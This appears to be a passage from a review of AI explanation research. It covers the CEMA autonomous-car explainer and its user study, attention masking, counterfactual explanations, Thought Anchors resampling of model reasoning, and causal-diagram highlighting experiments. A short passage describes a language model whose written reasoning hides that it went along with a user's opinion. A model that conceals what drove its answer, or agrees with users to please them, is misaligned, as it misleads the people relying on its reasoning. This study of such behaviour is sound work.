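| The car in front keeps its speed | 5 | 45 |
| An unrelated car turns off | 25 | 25 |
| The unrelated car drives on | 25 | 25 |

The lane change happens in 90% of the worlds where the car in front slows down and 10% of those where it doesn't, so the correlation between the two events is 0.8. The lane change happens in half the worlds whatever the unrelated car does, so its correlation with that car's behavior is 0. A program that followed the model would name the slowing car as the cause and leave out the unrelated one.

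The same method explains why people don't mention the clear lane. Suppose the next lane is clear in 98 of the 100 worlds, and the autonomous car never moves into a blocked lane. The lane change then happens in 50 of those 98 worlds. Like the oxygen in the forest fire, a clear lane is necessary but hardly varies, so its correlation with the lane change is only about 0.14.

Correlation can also be high for something that had no effect. Suppose a driver behind the slowing car brakes in 45 of the 50 worlds where that car slows and in five of the 50 where it doesn't, but has no effect on the autonomous car. We would expect the lane change in about 41 of the 50 worlds where this driver brakes and about nine of the 50 where they don't, which gives a correlation of 0.64 between the driver's braking and the lane change.

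This is one reason to fit a formula to all the features at once. Once the formula includes the car in front, the other driver's braking adds no useful information, and with enough simulated worlds its weight should fall towards zero. But the formula can only include listed features. If roadworks made the car in front slow down and also made the autonomous car change lanes, but weren't on the list, the system would wrongly identify the slowing car as the cause of the lane change.

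A more reliable method is to change one factor in a simulated world, leave everything else alone, and see whether the lane change still happens. Quillien and Lucas's full model intervenes in this way. Its result matches a simple correlation only when nothing influences both the factor and the outcome.

### How CEMA finds the goal

CEMA uses a separate calculation for teleological explanations. It divides the simulated worlds into those where the car changed lanes and those where it didn't, then compares the two groups on time to the destination, how sharply the car accelerated or swerved, whether there was a collision, and whether the car reached its destination. The largest difference becomes the explanation. In the lane-change scene, the largest difference was in time to the destination, so CEMA based its first answer to the passenger on that.

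Using the worlds in the table above could make this comparison misleading. Suppose the rest of the trip takes 40 seconds if the car in front keeps its speed, whichever lane the autonomous car is in. If the car in front slows down, the rest of the trip takes 45 seconds with a lane change and 60 seconds without one. Changing lanes therefore saves 15 seconds or makes no difference. But 45 of the 50 worlds with a lane change also have a slow car in front, so the average is 44.5 seconds in these worlds and only 42 seconds in the others, and the lane change would appear to lengthen the trip.

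CEMA avoids much of this problem by running a second set of simulations for goals, rolling time back only to just before the lane change. Gyevnar and colleagues do this because the result of the trip depends only on what the car does from then on. Starting later also means that the car in front is already slowing down when each simulation begins. If it kept slowing in all of them, CEMA would compare 45 seconds with 60 and find the right goal.

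The ranking also depends on the units. To decide whether saving 15 seconds matters more than a slightly sharper swerve, someone has to put both on a common scale, and a different scale could produce a different "main" goal.

### How well CEMA did in tests

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenes: the lane change, a right turn at a junction, the entrance to a roundabout, and a turn onto a main road in which another driver stopped to leave a gap. They simulated 100 worlds for each question and compared CEMA's answers with explanations that experts had written for the same scenes. CEMA identified the same causes as the experts. Its answers also stayed consistent when the question changed from "Why will you change lanes?" to "Why aren't you going straight?"

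The researchers then added traffic, increasing the lane-change scene to 20 vehicles. CEMA had to process 180 features in that scene, most of them irrelevant. Two other scenes grew to 16 vehicles, while the roundabout had room for only a few. CEMA still ranked the original causes highest, and it needed far fewer than 100 simulated worlds to find them. The weights barely changed when the researchers made the other drivers' behaviour less and less predictable.

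These results show that CEMA's answers are stable and not easily affected by bystanders. They are weaker evidence that it finds the real cause, since a method with a built-in bias can give the same wrong answer every time. The comparison with experts is meant to rule this out, but the experts had developed the planning software that CEMA was explaining, and they included Gyevnar and Albrecht, who co-wrote the CEMA paper. They knew the software well, which is a good reason to take their explanations seriously, but they may have described how it was supposed to behave rather than how it did. CEMA's answers could also match theirs because both fit what a sensible driver would do. Four scenes are also too few to estimate how often CEMA is wrong.

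A harder test would be to alter the planning software so that the car changed lanes whenever a lorry came within 30 metres behind it, and then check whether CEMA identified the lorry's distance as the cause. CEMA could not do so, because its features cover speed, acceleration, stopping and manoeuvres but not distance. At best, its explanation might be that the lorry was faster than the autonomous car.

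On a real road, a camera system might register a shadow as an obstacle. CEMA's features don't include errors of this kind, and in the tests the planning software always had the position of every vehicle. The method also needs a simulation that behaves like the car. In the tests, the same software drove the car and made its decisions in the simulated worlds. If developers used a stand-in for a driving system they couldn't simulate directly, CEMA's explanations would describe the stand-in rather than the system driving the car.

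In a separate study, members of the public rated CEMA's sentences, but people can't tell from an animation of a lane change what caused it inside the software.

### When the highlighted factor isn't the real cause

An explanation can sound right without being faithful to how the system made its decision. If a self-driving car changes lanes to reach an exit but its explanation cites a slowing car in front, a careful passenger can confirm that the other car was slowing, but not that this affected the decision, and may believe the explanation anyway. This error is harder to notice the more the explanation resembles what a human driver would say.

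To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers can change the factor it highlights and run the system again. If the fracture program reports a break and highlights a line on the X-ray as the cause of that result, they can edit out the line. If the program still reports a break, the line probably wasn't the cause. They can't be certain, because the image might contain two signs of a break, each enough on its own. Removing one would then leave the result unchanged, even though both mattered.

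Kim and Canny (2017) applied this idea to driving software in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They trained a neural network to steer from camera images. The network had an attention mechanism, which gives some parts of an image more weight than others. These weights can be shown as a map over the image, but some highly weighted regions had no real effect on the steering. Kim and Canny therefore masked the highly weighted regions one at a time, measured how much the steering changed, and kept only those that made a difference. The resulting maps had fewer highlighted regions and represented the network's behaviour more accurately.

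Masking can also mislead, because a road scene with a piece missing is unlike any image the network was trained on. The steering may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the missing piece was important.

A faithful explanation can still mislead people about the world. Most prediction software learns which things occur together, whether or not one causes the other. Suppose a program that estimates salaries has learned that people who rent penthouses tend to earn more. Its explanation might correctly show that it would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he had rented one. Renting a penthouse would cause the program to predict a higher salary, but it wouldn't raise what Tom actually earns.

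Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse the two. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. One group considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse. A second group also read that an AI system had used these factors to predict a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group read all of this and also that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had had the degree, the plant or the penthouse. Participants rated how well each factor predicted salary and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to earn more.

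The explanations made people more likely to treat the factors as real causes of a higher salary. In a second experiment, with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn found that the effect was weaker when participants read that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes. The researchers invented the explanations and added them to the text instead of highlighting words already there, so we can't say what bold type would have done. But a designer who puts "if Tom had rented a penthouse" in bold draws attention to the words that people misread, and may need to make the warning equally prominent.

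### Which sentences in a model's reasoning change the answer

Many language models, the systems behind chatbots, write out their reasoning before they answer. This can take thousands of words, so a reader might welcome bold type on the steps that decided the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding these steps in *Thought Anchors*. They used ten difficult maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they collected one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, with an average length of 144 sentences.

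The simplest method is to interrupt the model after each sentence of its reasoning and make it answer immediately. If the answers change a lot after a particular sentence, that sentence seems important. Calculations mattered most by this measure. But an early decision to try a new approach scores as unimportant if the model can't answer correctly until it has done the calculations that follow.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model carry on. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote something else at that point. They discarded cases where the replacement meant much the same as the original, and compared the final answers. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

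$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)},$$

where $p_{\text{with}}(a)$ and $p_{\text{without}}(a)$ are the shares of continuations that end in answer $a$ with and without the sentence. Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of continuations that keep a sentence and 30% of those that replace it, and answers "20" in the rest. Then $D$ is about 0.58. If the shares were the same with and without the sentence, $D$ would be 0.

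By this measure, the most important sentences were those where the model planned, or expressed doubt and rechecked its work. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less. A designer using the interruption method would therefore bold different sentences than one using resampling, even for the same reasoning.

For example, in one problem the model had to work out how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the first of those 20 would be a zero. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal, and from that point it was much more likely to reach 19. The interruption method missed this sentence because the model still had to do the conversion.

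Bogdan and colleagues also tried two methods that look inside the model. In the first, they stopped the model from attending to a sentence and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the words in each later sentence. In the second, they found parts of the model that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and noted which sentences these were. Both sets of results agreed only loosely with resampling, with average rank correlations of 0.20 and 0.22. For the first method, the correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

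Bogdan and colleagues consider this level of agreement substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling results vary by chance. But it is low for a designer who has to choose which sentence to highlight. The methods would often disagree about which sentence matters most, and there is no independent record of which one is right. Resampling has the advantage of measuring a change in the answer itself, and unlike blocking the model's attention, it doesn't put the model in an artificial state.

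Resampling can still miss causes. If the model would have corrected its mistake later anyway, replacing the sentence where it first did so may leave the answer unchanged. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with these cases and describe the work as preliminary. Testing every sentence in a piece of reasoning of average length also requires the model to write more than 14,000 continuations, which is practical in a laboratory but not for every question someone types into a chatbot.

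A rule that needs less computation, such as always highlighting the plan, would probably not work for every task. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied a similar analysis to problems whose premises contradict what models have learned about the world. With an ordinary prompt, the most influential sentences were those that recalled facts or dealt with uncertainty. When the prompt told the model to acknowledge first that the premises were counterfactual, accuracy improved, and planning and calculation became more influential. The influence of a given kind of sentence can therefore depend on the prompt. Experiments with people are needed to test whether readers can pick out the most influential sentences themselves.

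Even perfect resampling could only rank the sentences the model wrote, and the real cause may not be among them. Bogdan and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Suppose a user asks the fracture question and adds, "I think it's broken." The model agrees, and its reasoning mentions a faint line on the X-ray but not the user's opinion. The sentence about the line may well affect the answer, and a program could reasonably highlight it. To find out whether the user's opinion mattered more, researchers would have to delete it from the question and ask again.

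## Experiments with highlighted text and causal diagrams

Once a program has found the cause of its action, the reader still has to notice and use it. Most of the evidence on whether highlighting helps readers do this comes from education, where researchers have underlined and coloured parts of lessons since the 1930s and then tested students on them. The marked and plain versions of a lesson normally have the same content, whereas the versions compared in most experiments on AI explanations do not.

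### Highlighting in lessons

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Because the experiments use different tests, it gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations, written $d$ or $g$. If $d$ is 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the highlighted lesson scores higher than about 62% of students with the plain one.

In experiments published between 1938 and 2019, highlighting provided with a written text improved both memory and comprehension by an average of 0.44. When students did the highlighting themselves, the gain was 0.36 for memory and 0.20 for comprehension. The figure for provided highlighting is the relevant one here because users don't usually choose which words an AI system puts in bold.

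Other experiments on cueing, which many researchers call *signalling*, used lessons that combine words with pictures or animation. *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues, the better retention* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) estimated that cues improve retention by 0.27 and transfer to new problems by 0.34. A 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues found 0.53 for retention and 0.33 for transfer, according to a summary by the Australian Catholic University. *A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments* (Alpizar, Adesope and Wong, 2020) found a learning gain of 0.38. It also found benefits in the high-quality studies, so careless experiments probably don't account for the whole effect. *Signaling text-picture relations in multimedia learning* (Richter, Scheiter and Eitel, 2016) found a correlation of 0.17 between signalling and scores for transfer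 and comprehension, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.35. Signalling mainly helped people who knew little about the subject.

*Is it not too redundant?* (Désiron, Endres and Schneider, 2026) cites a review that pooled five signalling meta-analyses and found an effect below 0.2, which is surprisingly low given the figures above. This may be because the review also covered effects on mental effort, which tend to be smaller than effects on test scores. Either way, highlighting is likely to bring a modest improvement.

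Highlighting could also do harm if readers skip whatever isn't marked. Memory for the unmarked material is often no worse than without highlighting, but the style of the marking can matter. When people had three minutes to read a passage with the key information in capitals, they remembered less of the rest than people who read a plain version. Bold type did not have this effect.

Pictures differ from text because viewers can look straight at one part and ignore the others. In *An eye-tracking study of cueing effects in multimedia learning*, each item in a diagram changed colour when the narrator mentioned it. Viewers spent less time looking at less relevant areas and learned the marked information better, but they did not understand it more deeply.

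Highlighting also helps some readers more than others. *Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning from digital reading* (Mason, Ronconi and Carretti, 2023) compared university students who highlighted a digital text themselves, students who received it already highlighted, and a control group. Highlighting the text themselves did not reliably help students. Ready-made highlights were more useful to students who were good at resisting their first, automatic answer to a problem. Mason and colleagues suggest that these students may benefit more because they put more effort into the task. If the same is true of AI explanations, highlighting would be least helpful to the people most likely to accept an answer without thinking about it.

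### Why it might help

The usual explanation is that highlighting reduces searching. People can hold only a few unfamiliar things in mind at once. A student who hears about one valve while looking at a diagram of the whole heart has to find the valve before the narrator moves on, which leaves less attention for understanding what it does. Xie and colleagues describe an experiment in which an animation of the cardiovascular system darkened everything except the part under discussion.

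*The Signaling (or Cueing) Principle in Multimedia Learning* (2014) points out that cues can also show how material is organised. Headings do this for a chapter. In a diagram, a designer could give a cause and its effect the same colour to show that they belong together, which would help even a reader who had already found both.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea about effort using people's ratings of how hard the lessons were. Cues lowered these ratings by only 0.11 standard deviations, but the experiments with the largest drops also tended to show the largest gains in learning. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiments differed in many other ways, and a clearer lesson might both feel easier and teach more. Most of the experiments also measured effort with only one or two questions.

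"Effort" may be too broad a term here. Désiron and colleagues showed five groups a Photoshop video tutorial with the same narration but different amounts of on-screen marking. People who saw more marking remembered more and were better at applying what they learned. They reported less difficulty with how the video presented the material, but more mental effort overall. Perhaps the marking spared them from searching, so they put that effort into learning.

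If searching is the main problem, highlighting should help more when there is more to search. The sentence about the slowing car has 12 words, and most passengers will find the cause in it without bold type. A diagram with dozens of causes is much harder to use, so highlighting should make a larger difference there.

### Highlighting one path in a causal diagram

Kleinberg and Marsh, in *It's Complicated* (2021), ran an experiment that comes close to a clean test of whether highlighting the cause helps. They adapted a UK government causal diagram of body weight that has more than 100 factors. Their diagram used solid arrows for causes that promote an effect and dashed lines for causes that prevent it. Participants read about a person who wanted to manage their weight and chose the best of four suggestions.

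One group answered without a diagram. Another had the complex diagram, and a third had the same diagram with the factors and arrows relevant to the question in orange. The instructions explained that orange marked the most important information for the question. The two diagrams therefore had the same causal content, and only the colour and its explanation differed.

Kleinberg and Marsh recruited 300 US adults online and analysed the answers of 253, after some dropped out or failed a comprehension check on the diagrams. On the three questions with a single best answer, people shown the highlighted diagram were right 75.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those shown the plain complex diagram and 65.4% for those shown no diagram. The overall difference among the three groups was statistically significant (analysis of variance, $F(2, 250) = 5.19$, $p = 0.006$). The gain over the plain diagram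 was significant ($p = 0.006$), but the gain over no diagram was not ($p = 0.079$).

In a companion experiment with 263 people, Kleinberg and Marsh removed the irrelevant parts of the diagram instead of highlighting the relevant ones. The simplified diagrams had two to four factors. People who saw them were right 84.1% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw the complex diagram (68.1%) or no diagram (68.3%).

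Kleinberg and Marsh then broadened the test in *Less is more* (2023), asking about 12 everyday topics such as saving for retirement, choosing a college and raising money for charity. Each complex diagram had 12 factors and 12 to 16 arrows. They recruited 300 people for a test of simple diagrams and another 300 for a test of highlighting. The article gives an age range of 18 to 24 for the later samples, but the 2021 paper gives 18 to 64 for one of them, so the narrower range is probably a misprint.

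This time highlighting had a clear advantage over both alternatives. People with the highlighted diagrams were right 81.1% of the time, against 65.1% with the plain complex diagrams and 65.8% with none. Both differences were significant at $p < 0.001$, in a model that allowed for some people being better at the task and some topics being easier. The table shows the percentage of best answers in all five experiments in which Kleinberg and Marsh assigned people to a condition at random:

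| Experiment | No diagram | Complex | Highlighted | Simple | Simple plus a little extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, simple diagrams | 68.3 | 68.1 | – | 84.1 | – |
| Body weight, highlighting | 65.4 | 61.5 | 75.7 | – | – |
| 12 topics, simple diagrams | 59.0 | 60.4 | – | 72.5 | – |
| 12 topics, highlighting | 65.8 | 65.1 | 81.1 | – | – |
| 12 topics, extra information | 54.0 | 58.6 | – | 74.6 | 63.3 |

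People scored 14 points higher with highlighting than with the complex diagram for body weight, and 16 points higher for the 12 topics. Removing the irrelevant parts of the complex diagram raised scores by 16 points in two experiments and 12 in a third. The two methods seem about equally good for everyday topics, although no experiment compared them directly.

The results were different for an unfamiliar subject. Participants in the body-weight experiments also answered questions about an "alien dance-off", in which some aliens make others dance faster or slower. The diagrams had the same structure as the ones about weight, with aliens' names in place of the factors. Simple diagrams raised accuracy from 62.6% to 81.4%. Highlighting raised it only from 56.2% to 62.0%, an increase that was not significant ($p = 0.157$).

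The standard errors are consistent with highlighting having an effect between a two-point loss and a 13-point gain, so a moderate benefit remains possible. But even a 13-point gain is smaller than the 19 points that people gained from simple diagrams. This matters for AI explanations because how a driving program works is probably about as unfamiliar to most passengers as an alien dance-off. They may need a shorter explanation more than a highlighted one.

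### When highlighting changes which cause people pick

A fourth question about body weight had no single best answer, so Kleinberg and Marsh analysed it separately. In it, Daniel is overweight and likes watching TV and cooking at weekends. In the diagram, seeing food adverts influences diet, and diet influences weight. Two of the four suggestions were to add vegetables to his recipes, which affects diet directly, and to fast-forward through the adverts, which affects it indirectly.

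Without a diagram, 92.6% chose the vegetables and 2.5% chose the adverts. With the plain complex diagram, 79.5% chose the vegetables and 13.3% the adverts. With the path highlighted in orange, 64.0% chose the vegetables and 32.6% the adverts. Compared with the plain diagram, highlighting more than doubled the share of people who tried to help Daniel by having him skip the adverts.

This was probably not good advice. If skipping adverts had a 50% chance of improving Daniel's diet, and a better diet had a 50% chance of improving his weight, then changing his diet directly would work half the time and skipping adverts only a quarter of the time. In a fuller diagram, a distant cause can affect the outcome by several routes, so Kleinberg and Marsh don't treat either answer as correct. But the orange path changed what many people recommended, even though it contained no information about which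 suggestion would work better.

The other questions could not reveal this kind of influence, because the researchers always coloured the path that led to the answer they had chosen as best. Any tendency to follow the orange path would have raised participants' scores. To tell whether participants understood the diagram or just followed the colour, the researchers would have needed another group that saw an irrelevant path in orange.

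A participant who sees "healthy diet" in orange can also look for the suggestion that mentions food, without understanding how the rest of the diagram works. The experiments show that highlighting helped people use a diagram while they could see it, but they don't show that people learned anything from it.

### How much extra information is too much

In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh also tested how far a simple diagram can grow before it stops being useful. They added two factors and their arrows to each simple diagram and assigned 400 people to one of four conditions. Accuracy fell from 74.6% with the simple diagrams to 63.3% with the expanded ones ($p = 0.009$). The expanded diagrams were not significantly better than the complex ones (58.6%) or no diagram (54.0%).

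The additions were accurate, and some should have helped people rule out a wrong answer. One question was about a woman raising money for her cat's dental surgery. The extra part of the diagram showed that public recognition encourages donations, which was a reason to reject a suggestion to keep all donations anonymous. Kleinberg and Marsh conclude that any information beyond what a decision needs can distract people, and that the amount of extra information may matter less than whether there is any.

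That conclusion may be too strong. Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg (2023), in *Quantifying the Utility of Complexity and Feedback Loops in Causal Models*, gave 598 people eight questions with diagrams of different sizes and found a gradual decline:

| Factors in the diagram | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answers | 76% | 75% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 70% |

Increasing the number of factors from two to five made almost no difference, and increasing it to 11 lowered performance by only six points. The downward trend was significant ($p = 0.003$). The studies' results may differ because Korshakova and colleagues built many of their larger diagrams by adding detail around the relevant path, while the additions in *Less is more* could point towards another of the suggested answers. Extra information may do more harm when it gives people a competing idea about what to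 do.

Results from the smallest diagrams also show that people don't simply copy what they see. In one question, Jay works more than 60 hours a week and neglects his family. The two-factor diagram showed only that delegation leads to effective time management, and one of the suggestions was to hire more employees and delegate technical tasks. Even with hints this plain, people chose the best answer only about three-quarters of the time across the eight topics.

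In a second experiment, with 797 people, some diagrams included a feedback loop, in which two factors strengthen each other. For example, staying focused helps Jay manage his time, which helps him stay focused. People were right 74% of the time with a loop and 69% with a diagram of the same size without one. Korshakova and colleagues suggest that a loop may lead people to think about the system as a whole. Or it may just attract attention to that part of the diagram, as orange would. Either way, the number of factors isn't the only thing that makes a diagram easy or hard to use.

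Software that discovers causes in data is usually designed to produce as complete a diagram as possible. Korshakova and colleagues looked at 234 papers on such methods from five major AI conferences between 2000 and 2022 and found none that tested whether a person could use the result.

### Do people know how much they need?

A designer could offer a short explanation and let users ask for a longer one. In the last experiment in *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh let 800 people choose before each of the 12 questions whether to see no information, "just the basics", the basics plus a little extra, or everything. These options matched the four conditions of the previous experiment.

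| Choice | Share of choices | Best answers | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 21% | 64.6% | 4.92 |
| Simple diagram | 42% | 80.2% | 4.74 |
| Simple plus a little extra | 23% | 77.0% | 4.62 |
| Complex diagram | 14% | 69.7% | 4.46 |

People chose the simple diagram most often, and those who chose it did best. But 21% of the time, people turned down a diagram that would probably have helped them, and they tended to do so on topics where they felt more confident. More confident people were slightly less accurate overall (correlation −0.15). Unlike the calibration problems in experiments on automation, this one involves people misjudging their own knowledge, so they could reject useful help without particularly distrusting its source. However, people rated their confidence after answering the questions, so the difficulty of the questions may have affected their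 ratings.

In *Less is more*, the need for information varied widely by topic. People who chose no information were right 32% of the time on reducing a carbon footprint and 34% on mental health, compared with 65% and 69% for people with the simple diagram. On saving for retirement, accuracy was almost the same (74% without information and 75% with the simple diagram), and on buying a house, people without information did slightly better (84% compared with 82%). People with the complex diagram did not have the highest accuracy on any topic.

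The three-point gap between the simple and expanded diagrams was not significant ($p = 0.082$). A little extra information did much less harm here than when Kleinberg and Marsh assigned it at random. This could be because people chose their own diagrams, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort.

### Whether highlighting removes the harm of causal diagrams

Kleinberg and Marsh began this work because of an earlier result in *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh, Nickerson and Kleinberg, 2020). Causal diagrams helped people in unfamiliar situations, such as one about mind-reading aliens, but made their decisions worse on everyday matters such as managing weight. People with experience of a subject were less accurate and less confident with a diagram than without one. Kleinberg and Marsh later repeated the weight question with a different style of arrow and found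 the same loss of accuracy, so the arrows' appearance probably didn't cause it.

The later experiments didn't test whether highlighting can prevent the harm found in the 2020 study. The diagrams in that study were fairly small and made people's decisions worse, whereas the complex diagrams in the later experiments, without highlighting, made no significant difference compared with no diagram. Highlighting made these complex diagrams useful on familiar topics, with a gain over no diagram of 15 points for the 12 topics and a less certain 10 points for body weight. Testing whether it can also make a harmful diagram useful would require colouring the relevant path in the 2020 diagrams.

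Whether that would work depends on why those diagrams did harm. People may struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe. For example, someone who has had success with a particular diet may not know whether it counts as the "healthy diet" in the diagram. People may also be unable to tell which part of the diagram matters for the decision, and so pick a suggestion that fits an irrelevant part.

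Kleinberg and Marsh favour the explanation about relevance. The highlighted and plain diagrams had the same content, so they should have been equally hard to combine with existing beliefs, yet people did much better with the highlighted ones. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that people still tried to take in the whole diagram. If they ignored everything that wasn't highlighted in orange, they also had less to reconcile with their beliefs.

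The alien dance-off result also counts against this explanation. Nobody has beliefs about which alien slows down which, so finding the relevant part should have been the main obstacle and highlighting should have helped a great deal, but its effect was small and uncertain. The difference between the gains from highlighting for aliens (6 points) and for body weight (14 points) could be due to chance. Kleinberg and Marsh leave the question open.

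There is also evidence that the harm depends on how much people think they know. In another 2020 study, which they summarise, Kleinberg and Marsh changed how knowledgeable participants felt about a topic. The harm disappeared, but participants still did no better with the diagrams than without them. Explanations for experienced users, such as radiologists or professional drivers, may therefore need testing with those users, because a display that helps beginners could hinder them.

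### From good choices to calibrated trust

All the diagrams in these experiments were supposed to be correct, so a person who trusted every one blindly would have scored well. Detecting blind trust would have required a test that included some wrong diagrams.

The diagrams also described the world rather than an AI system. The orange path marked causes of a healthy weight or a successful fundraiser, and Kleinberg and Marsh chose it by hand for a decision they knew in advance. An AI system has to find the cause itself, which it sometimes gets wrong, and guess what the user wants to decide. For example, the slowing car is relevant to a passenger deciding whether to cancel a lane change, but less relevant to one deciding whether to use the self-driving car again in the snow.

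Kleinberg and Marsh did not measure trust, but they suggest how highlighting could affect it. A simple diagram may look incomplete to someone who knows the subject, while a highlighted one still shows all the other causes and could reassure them. Later work from the same research group gives this some support. In *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger* (2022), people trusted a causal diagram less when it left out causes they expected to see. Leaving out less expected causes raised their trust.

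This kind of trust depends on what people already believe, which can be wrong. Someone who thinks that vitamin C cures colds might lose trust in a diagram because it correctly leaves vitamin C out. So even if highlighting preserves trust by keeping the full diagram visible, that trust could be a poor indicator of whether the diagram is right.

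## The experiment that put an autonomous car's explanations in bold

CEMA is a program that answers passengers' questions about an autonomous car. Its user study comes closer to real AI explanations than the diagram experiments do, because its explanations came from software describing a car's own decisions. Participants answered questions about trust, and Gyevnar and colleagues showed a random half of them CEMA's explanations in bold. The study detected no difference in trust between the two groups, but it had little chance of detecting one.

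### What participants saw

Gyevnar and colleagues ran two surveys of people in the US whose first language was English, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first survey, 54 people watched short animations of a car seen from above and explained in their own words what it did and why. They wrote 408 explanations of the four scenes that the researchers had used to test CEMA. The researchers removed 26 that were empty, highly personal or obviously wrong. For each scene, they picked 25 from those with the highest quality ratings, so CEMA's explanations were compared with some of the best that people had written.

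In the second survey, 200 people each watched two of the four scenes. After each scene they rated ten explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they explained the car's actions. The ten came from a pool of 30, five generated by CEMA and 25 written by people. Half the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold and were told that the car had generated them.

The ten explanations were only partly random, although the published paper calls them a random sample. The rating counts in Gyevnar and colleagues' appendix show that all 100 people who watched the lane-change scene rated the same three explanations, while only 23 to 28 rated each of the others. The three were probably CEMA's, because the analysis uses each participant's average rating of CEMA's explanations, and a fully random draw would have left about one viewer in nine with none to rate. If so, everyone in the bold group saw some bold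 type.

To measure trust, the researchers asked people how far they agreed with nine statements about self-driving cars, on a scale from 1 to 5. They randomly assigned 101 participants to answer before they saw any explanations and 99 to answer afterwards. Nobody answered twice, so the "before" and "after" figures come from different people:

| Statement about self-driving cars (shortened) | Before | After | Difference |
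|---|---|---|---|
| I am confident in them | 2.65 | 2.70 | +0.04 |
| Their decisions are predictable | 3.10 | 3.33 | +0.23 |
| They are reliable and always correct | 2.30 | 2.32 | +0.03 |
| I feel safe relying on one | 2.43 | 2.58 | +0.15 |
| They make decisions quickly | 3.30 | 3.43 | +0.14 |
| I am wary of them | 3.88 | 3.84 | −0.04 |
| They decide better than novice drivers | 3.22 | 3.30 | +0.09 |
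| They decide better than experienced drivers | 2.38 | 2.55 | +0.17 |
| I would like to use them for making decisions | 2.42 | 2.60 | +0.18 |

### Did the explanations raise trust?

The average over all nine statements was 2.85 before the explanations and 2.96 after them. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusted for people's experience with autonomous vehicles and their ratings of the explanations, gave the same difference of 0.11 points (standard error 0.05, p = 0.03). This is equivalent to one participant in nine moving up by a point on every statement. People who had used autonomous vehicles scored 0.33 points higher than those who hadn't, which is three times the difference between the scores before and after the explanations.

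The published paper also gives a trust rating of 1.53, but this is the model's intercept, not the average rating. It is the trust predicted for someone who rated every explanation zero, which was not possible because the scale begins at 1.

Gyevnar and colleagues predicted that people who saw CEMA's explanations would trust autonomous vehicles more. But the people who answered afterwards had also read explanations by other people and watched a self-driving car complete two scenes without an accident. The study describes no group that watched the scenes and read nothing, or that read only CEMA's explanations. So the 0.11-point difference could come from CEMA's explanations, the human explanations or watching the car drive competently.

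As further evidence for CEMA, the researchers point out that people who rated its explanations highly also trusted self-driving cars more, while participants' ratings of the human explanations had no clear association with trust. They suggest from this that CEMA's explanations may improve trust more than explanations by non-experts do. But about half the participants answered the trust questions before they read any explanations, so the explanations can't have affected their answers. Some of the association may exist because people who already like self-driving cars rate the car's explanations more generously.

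### Did bold type change trust?

The model used the bold group as its baseline, so its estimate of 0.02 points for highlighting (standard error 0.05, p = 0.66) means that trust was 0.02 points higher without bold type. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of bold type runs from about −0.12 to +0.08 points. Taken at face value, this would rule out anything but a small effect.

However, the estimate includes the 101 people who answered the trust questions before they had seen any bold type. Suppose bold type changes trust by $h$ points in people who have seen it. It can't have changed the answers of people who hadn't, so the average effect over everyone is

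$$\frac{99}{200}\,h + \frac{101}{200}\times 0 \approx \frac{h}{2}.$$

To estimate the effect on people who had seen the bold type, we therefore have to double the interval, which gives −0.25 to +0.16. This is wide compared with the 0.11-point rise in trust after people read explanations. At the upper end, trust would have risen by about 0.19 points with bold type and 0.03 without it, so nearly all of the rise would have come from people who saw bold type. At the lower end, it would have come entirely from people who saw plain text.

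The published results don't include the more informative comparison, between bold and plain type among the 99 people who answered afterwards. Gyevnar and colleagues report a non-significant interaction between highlighting and people's average ratings of the explanations (p = 0.36), but their appendix shows that this term combines the average rating of CEMA's explanations with that of the human ones and doesn't involve highlighting. The supplementary material includes the survey responses and analysis code, so someone else could run the missing comparison.

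### Nine answers from one person

The standard errors are probably too small as well. The 200 participants each answered nine questions, giving 1,800 answers. Someone who feels safe relying on a self-driving car will probably also say they are confident in it, so nine answers from one person carry less information than single answers from nine people. The reported model allows some questions to have higher scores than others but has no term for differences between participants, so it treats the 1,800 answers almost as if they came from 1,800 people.

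A standard correction shows how much this could matter. If each person gives $m$ answers and the average correlation between them is $r$, the standard error for a comparison between groups of people should be larger by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With nine answers and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the factor is about 1.84. The standard error for the effect of seeing explanations then rises from 0.05 to about 0.095, and the interval around the 0.11-point gain runs from −0.08 to +0.30. A correlation of just 0.03 would raise the p-value above 0.05. The model accounts for some of the differences between people through their experience and ratings, but the remaining correlation is unlikely to be that low.

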